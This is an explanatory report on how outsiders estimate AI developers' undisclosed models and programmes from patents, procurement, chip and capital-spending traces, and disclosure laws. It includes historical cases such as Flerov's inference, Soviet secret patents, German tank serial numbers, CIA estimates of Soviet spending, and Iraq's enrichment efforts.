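# Inferring Undisclosed AI Capabilities from Patents, Procurement and Capital Spending

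## What might an AI developer leave undisclosed, and what can outsiders see?

Inferring undisclosed AI capabilities means estimating what a company or a military has built but not announced, based on the traces its work leaves. Companies file patents, armed forces publish tenders, data centres use chips, land and electricity, and listed firms report what they spend. These traces are indirect indicators, which outsiders can observe and use to infer the activity behind them. Governments use them to follow rivals, investors to value firms, and researchers to judge how fast the field is moving.

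An AI developer may hide a whole project or only how good its best model is, and outsiders need different evidence to detect each. A project whose existence a state or company hides is a covert programme. In the other case, the developer is well known, and outsiders know its buildings and roughly know its budget, but not the capabilities of its best undisclosed model, meaning a trained model that it uses internally and has not announced. Such a model is a large file of numbers on the developer's own servers, and staff can work with it every day for months without anyone outside hearing of it.

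### How far ahead are the models inside?

As of early 2026, undisclosed models at the leading AI companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones, the America First Policy Institute estimates in *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 policy essay. The institute, a Washington think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, attributes the gap mostly to ordinary product work. After training a model, engineers spend weeks teaching it to refuse harmful requests, building the infrastructure that makes it cheap enough to run, and improving it on the tasks customers care about. For instance, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

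The two-month figure is best read as meaning months rather than years. The essay gives no derivation for it, and the o3 case measures something slightly different, since the public knew about o3 during the wait. A gap in months is also a poor measure of a gap in ability unless one knows how much models improve in a month.

Outsiders can learn about unreleased models when developers choose to describe them. In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described an internal model that it called Model 2 and did not plan to release. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps on its own). Anthropic's risk report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, rated it "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released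 model. The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year.

By late November, the reported gap seemed much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies held models far more powerful than anything they had released. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some public evidence supports their claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. In these cases, the evidence is the model's output, which anyone competent can check without estimating spending or hardware.

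Mills also describes a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The two-month gap is roughly the time it takes to prepare a release. If a company stops releasing its best models, the gap between its internal and public models can keep growing. The America First Policy Institute already thought the gap was probably widening, because companies had begun to give selected partners access before the general public.

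Safe Superintelligence, founded by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had never released a model when the institute wrote, and the institute says that the US government therefore has no visibility into the company. For OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders can at least use the latest release as a minimum estimate of the developer's capabilities.

### Existence, resources, purpose and capability

An outsider may want to know whether a programme exists, what resources it has, what it is for, and what its models can do. These questions require different evidence, and answering one well may leave the others unanswered. For example, an observer can infer almost nothing about Safe Superintelligence's models from the fact that the company exists.

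The main question about a covert AI programme is whether it exists at all, which is already known for any company that advertises itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have hunted in the past. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips, unlike training the largest models.

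Outsiders can see most about a developer's resources, which are described using several technical terms. Training is the stage in which a developer runs enormous amounts of data through specialised chips to set the model's internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Compute means either the capacity of those chips or the amount of calculation done with them, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because chip types differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind of calculation, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Capital expenditure is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, servers and power equipment. A later section explains how to convert a sum of money into a number of H100e.

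Outsiders can identify the owner of most frontier AI chips, but not the building that houses them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the company that owns them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers facilities that house only about three million of the chips (15%), partly because the group looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet linked to an owner, but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

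Purpose is harder to infer from outside, because the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may show whether a workload is AI development or deployment. However, someone has to take those measurements, since satellite photographs don't provide them. When the buyer is a military, the wording of a tender may be better evidence of purpose than the hardware.

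Capability is what most people care about, and it is the hardest thing for outsiders to see. Even developers have trouble measuring it. In the same August report, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. Outsiders working from records of chip purchases are unlikely to judge capability better than the people who can run the model.

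### From a trace to a capability

Most inferences in this field follow the same chain. A trace points to a resource, the resource makes a training run of a certain size possible, and the training run produces a model with certain abilities.

Suppose an analyst finds a new building with an unusually large cooling plant on a satellite image. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) lists an H100's power draw as 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts. The servers around the chips also need power, and Koopmanschap and Barten put a facility of that size at about 10 megawatts. If the cooling plant looks sized for 10 megawatts of heat, the analyst estimates that the building holds the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. That estimate would be wrong if the hall were half empty, if the chips were a newer type that does more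 work per watt, or if the building held no AI chips at all. It could be a cryptocurrency mine, for example. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some of them far bigger than this building.

The amount of calculation in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. The analyst has an estimate of the first two, but the owner decides the rest, and may also split the chips between several experiments, rent half of them out, or join the site to another one. The hardware therefore gives only an upper limit on the run the site could have completed by itself in a given time, and the actual run may have been a tenth of that size.

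Inferring a model's capabilities from the size of its training run is even less certain. Developers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less compute, a trend known as algorithmic progress, and they do not publish all of them. Two runs of equal size at different companies, or at the same company a year apart, can produce quite different models.

These errors multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate at each of the three steps is typically off by a factor of two. If all three errors point the same way, the result is off by a factor of eight. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of 2 to the power of √3, or about 3.3. Even then, an estimate of 10 is hard to distinguish from a true value of 3 or 33. The calculation also treats capability as a quantity with a unit, like megawatts, but capability has no unit, so "three times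 as capable" is not a clear statement in the way that "three times as much compute" is.

When a known developer has released models, analysts can use public test results and estimates of the compute behind those models to check their chain of inference against past cases, then extend it one step further to an undisclosed model. They can't do this for a covert programme, so they have only the ceiling to work from and must borrow assumptions about skill and methods from other organisations.

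Some evidence skips the chain altogether. An employee talks to a reporter, a proof appears, or a company files a report with a regulator.

### What developers must already disclose

Outsiders would need indirect indicators less if the law required developers to disclose what they have. Current rules require this only in part, mainly because they grew out of product regulation and take effect when a product reaches the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat models that never leave the company. A model used only internally produces none of the user reports, outside research and press coverage that a released model produces whether or not its maker cooperates, and a regulator learns about it when the company decides to disclose it.

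California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and to post a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, which the office keeps confidential. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements while the bill was in progress. Kwon and Casper find two other weaknesses. The law requires developers to review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define the word. The state also receives the summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way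 to check them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the original article with one much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The state can use registration to identify developers, but not to learn which models they run internally or how good those models are, and a covert programme is unlikely to register.

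In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. It "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), whether these rules apply to a model that stays in-house. The argument that they do rests on the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper find that reading persuasive, but note that the detailed model reports, with test results and descriptions of capability, are due when a provider places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, European regulators mostly get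 a high-level description of the company's safety process.

In the US, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The framework covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones do. The section of the order that sets up the framework cannot be used to create any mandatory licence or preclearance. The White House finished the framework by early August, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft, but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework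 for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The 30 days count back from a planned release, so the period never begins for a model with no planned release. The America First Policy Institute calls this the undisclosed-models loophole. It acknowledges that the order also invites developers to ask whether a model "under development" meets the threshold, though it is unclear whether that would involve any testing. Compulsory measures have had a similar gap. When the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the leaked letter named those two models but did not mention successors. According to some reports, a successor finished training before the end of the month.

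A separate White House accord deals more directly with work inside the laboratory. Six companies signed the voluntary, one-page document on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls that monitor models during both training and deployment, along with audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Safe Superintelligence was not at the meeting.

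## How well did such indicators work on earlier secret programmes?

People were inferring secret programmes from indirect evidence long before AI, and in several cases their estimates can be checked against records that later became public. The cases below run from 1940 to 2003. They are not a representative sample, because historians write about the famous successes and the scandalous failures, and nobody can check an estimate of a programme that is still secret.

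### Papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. By early 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant stationed in Voronezh, where the university library still had its American physics journals. He searched them for reactions to the discovery. According to *Учёные ОИЯИ в Великой Отечественной войне*, a wartime history from JINR, the nuclear research institute where Flerov later ran a laboratory, he found none, and no recent papers on uranium fission by British, French or American scientists. A year or two earlier, fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet work on uranium.

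Flerov concluded that there was a secret project, and The New York Review of Books calls his conclusion right in its review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. The United States had a secret bomb programme by April 1942, and the Army took it over that summer as the Manhattan Project.

However, the reasoning was weaker than the conclusion. The papers stopped appearing in the summer of 1940, but not at the government's request. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces the silence to physicists who feared a German bomb. In June 1940 one of them, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything published on the subject in America. The government's own uranium committee was almost inactive at the time. When the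 physicist Leo Szilard raised secrecy with it in April, an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they felt the need. So someone who read the same journals in the autumn of 1940 and inferred a large American bomb project would have been more than a year early.

The silence also revealed the subject of the research but none of the results. The findings the physicists withheld included a measurement by Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could be built with graphite, and a paper by Louis Turner predicting the element later named plutonium. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to collect enough of the rare isotope deuterium instead. Flerov could tell that something was going on, but not which route the Americans were taking or how far they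 had got.

He was also already convinced before he saw the journals. According to JINR's account, he first wrote to Stalin in November 1941, when he expected the bomb to come from Germany. Much of the story rests on his own memory. The originals of both letters are lost, and only a draft of the second survives.

The Soviet government had better evidence than the missing papers. According to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history from Flerov's old institute in Leningrad, Soviet foreign intelligence had by October 1941 obtained one of the two reports of Britain's MAUD Committee, which had examined whether a uranium bomb could be made. The stolen report and the missing papers were independent evidence for the same conclusion. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by the following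 April on whether a bomb was possible (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). It is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have led to this order.

### Blank entries in a patent bulletin

Flerov could notice missing papers because he knew roughly what the journals should have contained. Patent records can show such gaps more systematically, as Soviet records did for a while.

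The Soviet state gave its inventors certificates instead of patents. Inventors received recognition and some money, and the state could use their inventions freely. A periodical called the *Bulletin of Inventions*, which several large American libraries received, listed the certificates two to four times a month. From 1959 it also listed many of the secret ones, giving only a number and a note that the entry was not for publication. Fadeev, Lerner and Moscona (2025) noticed in *Constructing the Soviet Patent Dataset* that the entries ran in order of technical class, so the class of a secret certificate must lie between those of its neighbours. Certificate 124377, issued in 1959, is still classified. The certificates on either side of it concern ways of separating solid materials, such as minerals from ore, so 124377 very probably does too.

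By one count, 491,617 Soviet certificates remain classified today. The United States had 6,471 active secrecy orders at the end of fiscal year 2024. A secrecy order bars the patent office from publishing an application and the inventor from discussing it.

An analyst in the 1960s could thus have plotted, year by year, the fields in which Soviet officials were hiding inventions, but it is less clear what the plot would have meant. The Ministry of Defence handled top-secret inventions in weapons and military equipment itself, and the *Bulletin* left no blanks for them, though these were the inventions a military analyst would most want to track. Fadeev and colleagues can recognise some of the certificates for these inventions by their reserved application numbers, but only after Russia has declassified them, and they can't infer the technical class of those still secret.

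The blanks that did appear often hid nothing of military interest. Martens (2021), in *Secrecy in the USSR and German Democratic Republic Patent Systems*, puts the secret share of domestic certificates at 36%, compared with 0.1 to 0.6% in the market economies he studied. In the late 1930s, the head of the light industry ministry's inventions department demanded more secrecy because foreigners might copy a method for processing leather. From 1941, the law let officials withhold civilian inventions as well as military ones. By 1984, almost 19% of applications reaching the civilian patent committee were marked as not for publication, and about four fifths of those carried only the lowest restriction, "for official use".

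East Germany's secret patents offer a rough test of whether a secrecy stamp indicated sensitive work. At reunification in 1990, West German officials inherited 950 secret patent files. They decided that about 500 covered subjects that needed no secrecy and soon published them. They published another 382 after telling the inventors and hearing no objection. The remaining 68 went to the defence ministry, which kept three secret for a time. East Germany had used patent secrecy much more sparingly than the Soviet Union, so a gap in the published Soviet patents was probably even weaker evidence of sensitive work.

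Simple counts of applications were worse. Soviet inventors filed 72,135 applications in 1964 and 145,910 in 1984, while American residents filed 72,317 and 61,841. Western economists found that the Soviet Union was falling behind technologically in this period, but the counts suggested that it had pulled far ahead. Soviet factories were meeting targets for the number of applications, which were among the targets planners used to judge them.

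When the US patent office suspended a sensitive application under a secrecy order, outsiders saw no sign of it until the government lifted the order and the inventor obtained the patent. An unusually long wait between application and grant could then reveal that the patent had been secret, but by then the knowledge was of little use to a rival. The office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during the Second World War and withdrew them en masse at the end. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2019) finds that the orders apparently did keep sensitive technology out of public view.

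### Serial numbers on German tanks

The best-known success of this kind came from numbers that German factories stamped on tanks and their parts for their own bookkeeping. In early 1943 the economic warfare staff at the American embassy in London began collecting these markings from captured and wrecked equipment. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who worked on the project, described it in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947).

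The textbook version of the problem assumes that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total N, and that the tanks an army captures are a random sample of them. If the army has seen k tanks and the highest number among them is m, the best unbiased estimate of the total is

N = m + m/k − 1

The k numbers seen have k gaps below and between them. Together these gaps contain the m − k numbers not seen, so the average gap contains (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. The gap above the highest number seen is just as large on average, and adding it to m gives the formula.

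Suppose the captured tanks carry the numbers 17, 58, 102, 139 and 180, so m is 180 and k is 5. The estimate is 180 + 36 − 1, or 215 tanks, which is rough because it rests on only five tanks. If the true total is 215, estimates from different samples of five would have a standard deviation of 36, compared with about 10 for samples of twenty. The method can also rule out much higher totals. If the factory had made 1,000 tanks, the chance of five random ones all being numbered 180 or lower would be about 1 in 5,000.

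In practice, makers used different blocks of numbers and some series skipped, so the analysts had to work out each system before they could count anything. Gearboxes were especially useful because their numbers ran in unbroken sequences. After the war the Allies captured the German production records, and Ruggles and Brodie could compare actual monthly output with their own estimates and with those from conventional intelligence, which drew on sources such as agents and prisoners.

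| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimates were almost 40% too high for the first of these months and within 10% for the other two. The conventional estimates were between four and a half and eight times too high. The project began only in 1943, so all three serial-number estimates were of past output, which is easier to estimate than current output. But the method also worked on recent production. The analysts used mould marks on the road wheels of just two Panther tanks to work out how many moulds the Germans were using, and asked British wheel makers how much a mould could produce. From this they estimated that Germany had built 270 Panthers in February 1944, and the records show 276.

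Capability was hardly an issue in this case, because anyone who could read a tank's serial number could also examine the tank. American analysts used captured equipment from the Korean War in much the same way. Sinkov, a National Security Agency official, wrote in *Soviet Science and Technology* (1954–55) that studies of captured Soviet equipment covered materials, design and suitability for mass production, and sometimes also established how many items had been made and at which plant. To get such a sample, the United States offered $100,000 to any pilot who delivered a MiG-15.

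Sinkov had much less faith in published Soviet statistics. They mostly gave percentage changes, with few absolute amounts, and some presented planned output as actual. Gearbox numbers could be trusted in large part because the factory used them to keep track of its gearboxes, whereas the published statistics were meant for readers. A factory that knew how the enemy was using its numbers could have scrambled them.

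### What Soviet weapons cost

For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union published its defence budget as a single figure, about 17 billion roubles in 1975, which no Western analyst believed. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made its own estimate by counting tanks, ships, missiles and soldiers, largely from satellite photographs and intercepted communications, estimating what each cost to buy and run, and adding up the results.

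The agency hoped to learn a lot from the total. Its first head of economic research, Max Millikan, wanted economic analysis to show how large a threat the Soviet Union could afford, what kind of threat it was investing in, and what it intended (Haines and Leggett, *Watching the Bear*). The share of the economy that went to defence, known as the burden, mattered for all three questions.

*Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles, 1970–1975*, which the CIA published in May 1976, put defence spending at 11 to 13% of gross national product. The previous estimate had been 6 to 8%. The new estimate for 1975 was 50 to 55 billion roubles, and for the years that both estimates covered, the new rouble total was about twice the old one.

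The CIA's estimate doubled mainly because the agency had revised its rouble prices, and the Soviet armed forces were no larger than before. For example, if analysts count 1,000 tanks and believe that each costs 100,000 roubles, they report spending of 100 million roubles. If they then learn that each tank costs 200,000 roubles, they report 200 million for the same 1,000 tanks. The CIA had been working out many rouble prices from American costs and had assumed that Soviet arms factories were more efficient than they were. The paper correctly concluded that defence weighed more heavily on the Soviet economy than the agency had thought and that the arms industry was less efficient. If anything, this was mildly reassuring about Soviet strength, but many people who saw only the doubled total took it as evidence of a military build-up.

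The agency also published a dollar estimate of what it would cost the United States to buy and run the same forces. This estimate used American prices, so the discovery about roubles hardly changed it. Readers who compared the two series could see that the discovery was about prices.

The accuracy of the revised figure is harder to judge. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the previous official figure. This confirmed that the published budgets had been false, but the CIA's estimate was higher still, and economists have never agreed on the real burden. Even officials in Moscow may not have known it, because planners set Soviet prices. The counting also had problems. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons procurement had barely grown since 1976, after several years of reporting steady growth.

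James Noren, who worked on these estimates at the agency for many years, thinks they did more good than harm. Haines and Leggett quote his view that without them American opinion of Soviet military programmes would have been more alarmist and American defence spending much higher. He is defending his own work, but a count with badly estimated prices is plausibly better than no count.

### Iraq before 1991: watching for the wrong machine

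In the 1980s Western governments knew Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, and they watched its purchases for signs of a uranium enrichment plant. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Most countries that had begun enriching uranium in recent decades used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders made from special steels, alloys or carbon fibre. Iraq tried to buy centrifuge technology, and foreign intelligence services detected part of this effort.

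These indicators did not reveal Iraq's larger enrichment programme, which used electromagnetic separators. These machines fire a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 ions slightly more, so they can be collected separately. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb, dropped the method soon after the war because it used enormous amounts of electricity, and later declassified most of the details. Few analysts expected anyone to use it again.

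As a result, they were looking for the wrong purchases. An electromagnetic plant needs large pieces of iron, copper windings, vacuum pumps and heavy power supplies. These all have ordinary industrial uses, and export controls at the time largely did not cover them. Iraq made many of the parts itself and bought others without causing alarm. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq regularly, but they checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and Iraq had not declared its main separation plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

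A defector and inspectors exposed Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The defector described it, and that June the inspectors photographed trucks hauling the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. The IAEA's consolidated report to the UN Security Council in 1997 describes a large, well-funded effort that had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium by the time of the war. So even a correct estimate of Iraq's spending would have made the programme look more advanced than it was.

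### Iraq after 2001: the aluminium tubes

American analysts learned this lesson, perhaps too well. In 2005, the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that the shock of 1991 had made analysts more inclined to assume that Iraq was hiding more than they could see.

In early 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy some 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. Each was 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Analysts got samples to measure when a shipment was seized in Jordan that summer. International rules restricted Iraq's purchases of such tubes because the alloy is strong enough for the rotor of a gas centrifuge. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint assessment of the US intelligence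 agencies, most agencies agreed and treated the attempted purchase as strong evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories had built such machines, disagreed. They pointed out that Iraq already used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions as the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets, and that inspectors had seen them in the 1990s. The tubes were also poorly suited to be rotors. Their walls were about three times as thick as those in the older centrifuge design that the CIA compared them with, and Iraq had been working on more advanced rotors before 1991, so using these tubes would have been a large step backwards. Their anodised surface would protect a rocket stored in the open but cause problems inside a centrifuge.

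The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the estimate itself. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, citing the very large quantity, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and how little they had done to keep the purchase quiet. The Energy Department also thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, but it still accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme.

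The CIA's reading persisted because Iraq had asked for tighter manufacturing tolerances on the tubes than a cheap rocket seemed to need. Army analysts who specialised in conventional weapons backed the CIA on this point. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications to try to make an inaccurate rocket more accurate without redesigning it. The group's 2004 report concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets and that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

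This is the problem with dual-use goods, which suit both an innocuous purpose and a forbidden one. The CIA had shown that the tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors after some reworking, but it gave too little weight to how well they suited rockets. It needed to compare the two uses (a later section quantifies this kind of comparison). Analysts also cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. But these too had ordinary uses, and they looked suspicious largely because the analysts already believed that the tubes were for centrifuges.

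### What the successes had in common

Counting helped when each unit represented a specific thing. One gearbox number stood for one tank, whereas a Soviet inventor's certificate could cover a missile part or a better way to treat leather. In 1976 the CIA revised its rouble totals but kept its tank counts. AI chips are more like tanks than certificates, because a chip of a known type has a known speed, but unlike tanks they also have civilian uses.

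Iraq's purchases were hard to interpret because so many of them had an innocent explanation. Before 1991 this let a real nuclear programme pass as ordinary industry, and in 2002 it let analysts mistake ordinary rocket production for a nuclear programme. A stricter or looser standard of suspicion would have made one of these mistakes less likely and the other more likely. Knowing more about Iraqi rockets would have helped, but nuclear analysts had little reason to study them. Flerov was in a better position because publication in a crowded field of physics seldom stops by accident, and he worked in that field himself.

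Flerov reached a conclusion that fitted what he already believed, and so did the CIA in 2002. Moscow could compare Flerov's letter with the MAUD report. In Iraq, an independent check became available late in 2002, when inspectors returned. On 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion began, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that the aluminium tubes were for anything but rockets.

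## What do patent filings reveal?

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner must publish a description of how the invention works. Rivals, investors and intelligence agencies read these descriptions to learn what a company is working on. In a comment on IPWatchdog's *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, one reader recalls that Japanese companies' patent engineers were already very good at this nearly 50 years ago.

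PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) explains that a patent has two main parts. In the specification, the inventors describe what they built and why. In the claims, lawyers define exactly what the owner can stop others from doing, which is usually much narrower than what the specification describes. An analyst who wants to know what a company is working on reads mostly the specification.

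Every patent also comes with standard details that analysts can search and count. The priority date is the date the applicant first filed for the invention, so it is the best clue to when the inventors did the work. The inventors' names can show whom a company has hired and which universities it works with. If a group of well-known inventors stopped filing, an analyst might suspect secret work, as Flerov did when physicists stopped publishing, but the inventors may just have changed jobs.

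Patent offices assign each patent one or more codes from a hierarchy of technical classes, so anyone can search for every patent on speech recognition, for example. Patents also cite earlier patents and papers, and a patent that many later ones cite has probably been influential. Countries can rank differently by patent count and by citations. According to *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), Chinese applicants obtained 220,463 AI patents between 2010 and 2023 and American applicants 80,371, but the United States led in citations.

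Some specifications name the chips the inventors used to test their method. This detail bears most directly on compute, but applicants do not have to include it.

### From single filings to a trend

Analysts can rarely learn much about a whole programme from a single patent, so they usually count many patents and look for changes. They first decide which patents are about AI, and the result depends heavily on this choice. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) applied four existing definitions of AI to US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. One definition comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

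| Definition | How it selects patents | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Terms such as "neural network" or "robotics" in the text | 54,145 |
| Science | Citations to scientific work on AI | 178,004 |
| WIPO | Combinations of keywords and class codes | 158,652 |
| US patent office | A machine-learning classifier trained on patent text and citations | 595,047 |

About 732,000 patents met at least one of the four definitions, but only 10,062 (1.37%) met all four. Part of this disagreement arises because some definitions are broader than others. Only 54,145 patents met the keyword definition, so the overlap could not have exceeded 7.4%. But fewer than one in five of those patents met all four definitions, so the definitions also cover different inventions.

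AI patenting was accelerating towards the end of the period under the keyword and WIPO definitions, but slowing under the other two. AI's share of US patents in 2019 ranged from 3% to 17%, depending on the definition. A claim that a country has doubled its AI patents therefore means little unless we know which definition was used.

Each way of selecting AI patents has a weakness. Class codes lag behind new technology, so examiners file new kinds of invention under general headings for a while. Keyword searches pick up unrelated patents and miss those with unusual wording. For instance, many of OpenAI's patents use the term "generative response engine" for the company's model, so a search for "ChatGPT" in the claims would miss them. Trained classifiers are more accurate, but their selections can be hard to explain. All of these methods also cover far more than frontier models, since a patent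 on a factory camera that spots faulty parts can count as AI too.

The analyst next has to count inventions instead of documents. A company may file the same invention in several countries, and analysts group these filings into a patent family. This is why published totals for one company can look contradictory even though they could all be right. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* counts 140 patents, while PatentVest counts 69 families and estimates that they describe only 34 to 36 distinct inventions.

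Chinese patent records need particular care. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2024), in *Creating the China Patent Dataset*, found one application by the Naval University of Engineering that appears under three publication numbers. Filing an application costs 900 yuan, but China's patent office examines it only if the applicant asks and pays another 2,500 yuan, and many never do. Many local governments and companies reward applications whether or not they lead to a patent, so the number of Chinese applications partly reflects these rewards.

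Patent ownership can also be unclear. A subsidiary may file under its own name, and *Owning the Intelligence* had no information on the applicant for about 17% of its AI patents. Acquisitions can obscure who did the original work. According to PatentVest, 16 of OpenAI's 69 patent families came with the chip start-up Rain and four with the database company Rockset. OpenAI filed the other 49 itself, none with a priority date before mid-2022. Someone who mistook Rain's patents for OpenAI's own work could conclude that OpenAI was designing AI chips in 2018.

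With clean data, the analyst can look for changes. Worldwide applications on agentic AI rose 59% in a year and 137% in two, according to *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), an annual report by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS. The rise is probably real, but companies were already selling AI agents when the figures came out in July 2026. A sudden jump can also reflect older work. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, became the largest holder of generative AI patents with nearly 3,000 families, according to Mondaq's *Global AI Patent Surge*, which summarises WIPO data. SoftBank filed virtually all of them in 2023, but patent offices didn't publish them until 2025.

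### Chips named in Chinese military filings

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records about the Chinese military's use of AI. The Jerusalem Post and the Taipei Times (2025) carried it. The patents were useful mainly for showing what hardware researchers used and what purpose they had in mind.

Reuters looked at two years of patent filings by academics at the military's National University of Defense Technology and at the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities under US sanctions with a history of defence research. It found 35 applications that mentioned using Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, designed as a substitute. The US Commerce Department had banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022. As late as June 2025, the Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system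 that detects targets in remote-sensing images, and reported that the system had been trained on A100s.

These filings are good evidence that the institutions had access to A100s but poor evidence of how many, because a team can train a small image-recognition model on a handful of chips or even one. Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had bought the chips before the ban, since the documents do not give export dates. An Nvidia spokesman said that small quantities of old, second-hand chips did not enable anything new. That may be true of the chips behind these 35 applications, but the filings do not show whether the same institutions had thousands more. Applicants were also free to leave out the hardware, so the 35 applications are only those that mentioned it.

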